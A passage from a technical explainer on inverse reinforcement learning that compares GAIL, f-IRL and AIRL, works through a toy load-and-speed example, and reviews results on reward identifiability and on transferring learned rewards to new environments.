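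Stopping shortly before a perfect match doesn't help. If the learner still picks the wrong speed for 10% of heavy loads and 1% of light ones, the optimal discriminator gives a reward of 0 to both mistakes, 0.75 to going slow with a heavy load and 0.70 to going fast with a light one. Always going slow averages 0.37 and always going fast averages 0.35, so a robot that must use one speed for all loads would go slow. If the error rates were swapped, it would go fast. The expert is the same either way, so this preference comes entirely from the learner's remaining mistakes.

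*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) includes GAIL in a test of transfer between small random environments. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was scored by how far its policies fell short of the best possible entropy-regularized return in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. On the more varied of two sets of training environments, reusing GAIL's reward gave a shortfall of 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a policy cloned from the expert's demonstrations.

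Ni and colleagues argue that adversarial rewards cannot train a new policy from scratch. In each round, the discriminator changes and the policy takes only one step on the resulting reward, so the final reward has only ever had to improve a policy that was already nearly right. Fu and colleagues describe the same problem, saying that a reward can "forget" the signal it gave to earlier policies. To reduce it, they trained their discriminator on samples from the previous 20 policies as well as the current one.

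The alternative that Ni and colleagues propose, f-IRL, keeps the reward separate from the discriminator. It uses a reward r_θ(s) with parameters θ and repeatedly trains a policy on it with an entropy bonus. It then moves θ against the gradient of an f-divergence between the expert's distribution over states, ρ_E(s), and the policy's, ρ_θ(s). For episodes of T steps and an entropy weight α, this gradient is

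(1/(αT)) · Cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ), with h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u),

where the covariance is over the policy's trajectories. For the forward KL divergence h(u) = −u, so a step against the gradient raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the policy. A discriminator may still estimate the ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ. At a perfect match the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the first sum is the same for every trajectory and the covariance is zero. Updates stop there, but r_θ keeps the values that produced the match.

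Ni and colleagues tested the learned reward by discarding the original policy and training a new one on that reward. With a single demonstration, the new policies reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also keeps a separate reward, did about as well, with 93%, 92%, 96% and 79% on the same tasks, in that order. The benefit therefore seems to come much more from keeping a fixed reward and training the policy on it properly than from the choice of divergence.

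In another experiment, the target was a uniform distribution over a square room that the agent enters at one corner. The rewards from f-IRL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning rose with distance from that corner, which makes sense because distant states need more reward to be visited equally often. The discriminators of GAIL and f-MAX had a different pattern, and training an agent with them as the reward would not have produced a uniform distribution.

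### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to leave a usable reward behind. Let D_E = 1 − D be the probability that a pair came from the expert. AIRL gives the classifier the form

D_E(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

In AIRL, the network learns only f, and the algorithm takes the learner's action probability π(a | s) directly from the policy. The log-odds log(D_E/(1 − D_E)) are then f(s, a) − log π(a | s), and AIRL uses them as the reward for training the policy. Since −log π averages to the policy's entropy, the policy step is reinforcement learning with reward f and an entropy bonus of weight 1.

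For an optimal classifier, the log-odds equal log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the expert and learner spend in state s. Solving for f gives

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( d_E(s)/d_π(s) ).

At a perfect match, the second term vanishes, leaving the expert's log-policy. The classifier still outputs 1/2, as in GAIL, but here it does so because f equals log π, so f need not be constant. If the expert maximizes its return plus its entropy, log π_E(a | s) is the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

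In the load problem, this reward can be used to choose a single speed if the expert sometimes errs. Suppose the expert picks the wrong speed for 10% of heavy loads and 1% of light ones. Always going fast then averages (log 0.1 + log 0.99)/2 ≈ −1.16, and always going slow averages (log 0.9 + log 0.01)/2 ≈ −2.36. Going fast is therefore better, provided the expert avoids serious mistakes more carefully than minor ones. If the expert never errs, f is as unconstrained on the two wrong choices as GAIL's discriminator is.

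The advantage works here because the choice of speed has no later consequences. In general, the advantage of an action depends on where the action leads, so it has the same defect as the shaped reward in the three-state example. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. To separate the two, they let f depend on the next state and split it into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

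The intention is that g learns the reward, while h absorbs the shaping. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, the advantage has exactly this form, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side depends only on s, so the right side must be the same for all states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step. If a chain of such shared predecessors connects every two states, V − h is constant over the whole environment, so h equals V and g equals r, each up to a constant. A policy trained on g in a new environment is then also optimal for r.

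This result makes strong assumptions. The expert must maximize entropy with a known temperature λ (here 1), training must reach its optimum, transitions must be deterministic, the environment must connect its states in the way just described, and the true reward must depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues also state a converse theorem, that a reward with the right optimal policies under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This theorem needs the same assumption about the true reward, because a true reward that depended on actions would itself have the right optimal policies under all dynamics.

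*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learns a reward r(s, a) that depends on actions as well as states. It ties the shaping potential to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. This selects one of the rewards that differ by shaping, but demonstrations from a single environment aren't enough to confirm that it is the expert's reward.

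### Transfer experiments with AIRL

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent received a reward of 1 for leaving one particular state. When the learned reward depended only on the state, g(s), AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the retrained policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

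The next experiments used two simulated control tasks. In the first, an agent learned to go around the left side of a wall and later had to go around the right side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the second, the demonstrator was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the test ant had two shrunken, disabled front legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, the test ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs.

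| Disabled ant | Average return over 5 runs |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy trained on a reward from GAN-GCL, state-only | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy from the original ant, without retraining | −58.8 |

GAN-GCL is a predecessor of AIRL that classifies whole trajectories. It also did poorly on most tasks that involved no transfer, so its low score here is weak evidence about transfer.

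The reward AIRL learned was clearly reusable, but a policy trained on it achieved only 41% of the return of one trained on the true reward. The comparison with GAIL shows that a policy trained on an ant with four working legs fails when two are disabled, but it doesn't test GAIL's discriminator as a reward. In the control tasks, g was a linear function of the state, and only h was a neural network. The reward for running forwards is probably close to linear in the ant's velocity, so AIRL's success may be partly due to a small reward class that suited the task.

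The state-only restriction can also make imitation worse. On HalfCheetah without transfer, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward on states and actions and 892 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811. On Ant, the drop was smaller, from 1,239 to 1,089.

### Later criticism

Ni and colleagues could not get AIRL to work well, even after what they call "tremendous tuning". Its policy reached 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and about 1% or less on Hopper, Walker and Ant. A new policy trained on the reward AIRL learned for HalfCheetah got a slightly negative return. They had rewritten AIRL to use a newer policy optimizer and a state-only discriminator, so the failure may partly come from these changes, but they cite two other groups with similar experiences. Ghasemipour and colleagues reported high AIRL scores, but their version learns only a policy, so those scores don't rebut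 these findings.

They are inconsistent about whether AIRL recovers a reward. They list it among the adversarial methods whose final reward is useless for training from scratch, but in their comparison of methods they say it recovers one. AIRL's theory supports the second view, because at the optimum f retains the expert's log-policy. The retraining result suggests that practical training may not get close enough to that optimum.

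For the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues report returns of 141.1 with the reward learned by f-IRL and 145.5 with the reward learned by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their comparison with AIRL is weak because they probably copied the scores for AIRL and the true reward from Fu and colleagues, whose scores are identical. Differences of 10 or 15 points between separate sets of experiments are not good evidence that one reward transfers better than another. The −29.9 they give for GAIL is its score on the maze task in the earlier paper.

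Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) object to AIRL for a different reason in *RILe*. They argue that it inherits the weak guidance of adversarial imitation in high-dimensional tasks because it ties its reward tightly to the discriminator's output. RILe instead trains a second agent to choose the learner's rewards, and uses the discriminator's output to reward that second agent. The learner's rewards adapt to its current stage, which may speed up learning. This does not solve the transfer problem, because a reward adapted to one learner's progress may not suit a new learner in a different environment.

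### Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations from a different environment can remove ambiguity that more demonstrations from the same environment cannot, even if the expert never errs. In the load problem, suppose the expert must also use one speed for all loads, and a share q of the loads is heavy. Always going fast earns w₁ + q·w₂, so the expert goes fast if q is below −w₁/w₂ and slow if q is above it. The switch is at q = 2/3 for the weights (1, −1.5) and at q = 1/10 for (1, −10). If the expert goes fast at q = 0.3 and slow at q = 0.4, the ratio −w₁/w₂ lies between these values, and a test at q = 0.35 halves the interval.

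When experts maximize entropy with a known λ, one environment determines the reward up to a shaping term from a set U₀, and another with different transitions determines it up to a term from a set U₁. Together, they leave only the terms that are in both sets. Each set has |S| dimensions and contains the constants, so the reward is known up to a constant exactly when U₀ and U₁ together span 2|S| − 1 dimensions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses this condition as a rank test on the two transition matrices. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Two experts in the same environment can also suffice if they discount the future at different rates.

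The same paper proves that no number of experts can identify the whole reward if part of the state, like the weather, evolves independently of everything else. But a function of the weather alone is a shaping term wherever the agent can't influence the weather, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best there. The recovered reward transfers to a new environment if all the remaining ambiguous terms are shaping terms there too, and the paper also gives a rank test for this. In a gridworld with random wind, four experts facing different wind distributions were enough to predict the best behaviour under any other wind distribution, although the reward was still not identifiable.

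A model of a firm's investment shows how a restricted reward class can help. The state is one of 400 combinations of the firm's capital and a productivity level that the firm can't influence. Two experts facing different amounts of productivity noise gave a rank of 552, below the 799 required for full identification, but their demonstrations still determined the best policy under much larger noise. When the paper assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, demonstrations from two experts identified all three weights exactly, with no unknown constant.

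These rank tests assume perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how misleading they can be with finite data. In its example, state 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 0 gives none. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β, and the other actions make no difference. The rank condition holds for every positive β. But with β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the expert chooses that action 49.8% of the time, while an expert with the opposite reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. This difference would reach two standard errors only after about 50,000 visits to state 0.

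A learner could therefore easily infer the reward with the wrong sign. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, the policy for the true reward stays there with probability 0.66, while the policy for the reversed reward stays with probability 0.36.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with the angle θ between the two sets of shaping terms, ignoring the constants they share. If both experts are within ε of optimal for the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). In the example, θ is roughly proportional to β, so halving β roughly quadruples the bound. In their gridworld experiments, two experts faced wind from different directions, and the inferred rewards transferred better as stronger winds increased θ.

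The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, 4 actions and rewards as large as the temperature, it exceeds 10¹⁵, so although the theorem explains what makes transfer easier, it gives no usable error estimate.

They also bound the loss when a reward learned in one environment is used in another. The bound grows with the largest angle between the two environments' shaping terms, so a slight change in the transitions causes little loss. This result depends on the entropy term, which makes the best policy change gradually with the reward. But according to the same paper, their 2023 work showed that a reward transfers exactly to every small change in the transitions only if it is correct up to a constant.

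### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

Some environments reveal much more about the reward than others, so Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. Their rewards are weighted sums of known features. After each round, the method calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each available environment would depend on the weights that are still uncertain, and picks the environment where this dependence is greatest. The error across the available environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment can add error from directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce this added error.

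The table shows the worst shortfall over the 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. The training sets contained 10 environments. In some sets, the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, and in others the differences were uneven.

| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
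| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One robust policy, several environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, cloning did better on both sets than learning a reward, which contradicts the common claim that a reward transfers better than a policy. Learning a reward did better only with demonstrations from several environments. Even then, its advantage was modest on the evenly diverse set, where a single policy trained for robustness came fairly close. These environments have only 20 states, and it isn't known whether the pattern holds for the control tasks on which Fu and colleagues tested AIRL.

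In a second experiment with 100 mazes, choosing the environment needed only 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. The method often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. An expert who maximizes entropy wanders at random in such a maze, which reveals that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

Even adding more environments can't separate the temperature λ from the reward's scale. Villin and colleagues therefore assume that λ is known, and they show that a wrong value adds an error proportional to how suboptimal it makes the expert appear. Whether the reward's scale matters depends on the decision. For the expert who errs 10% of the time with either load, λ = 1 gives the weights (2.20, −4.39), and λ = 0.5 gives half of each. The best single speed is the same for both values of λ. But suppose that repairing the broken weighing scale reduces the reward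 by 1 per episode. Choosing the right speed for each load earns 1.10 more than the best single speed if λ = 1, and 0.55 more if λ = 0.5, so the repair is worthwhile only if λ = 1.
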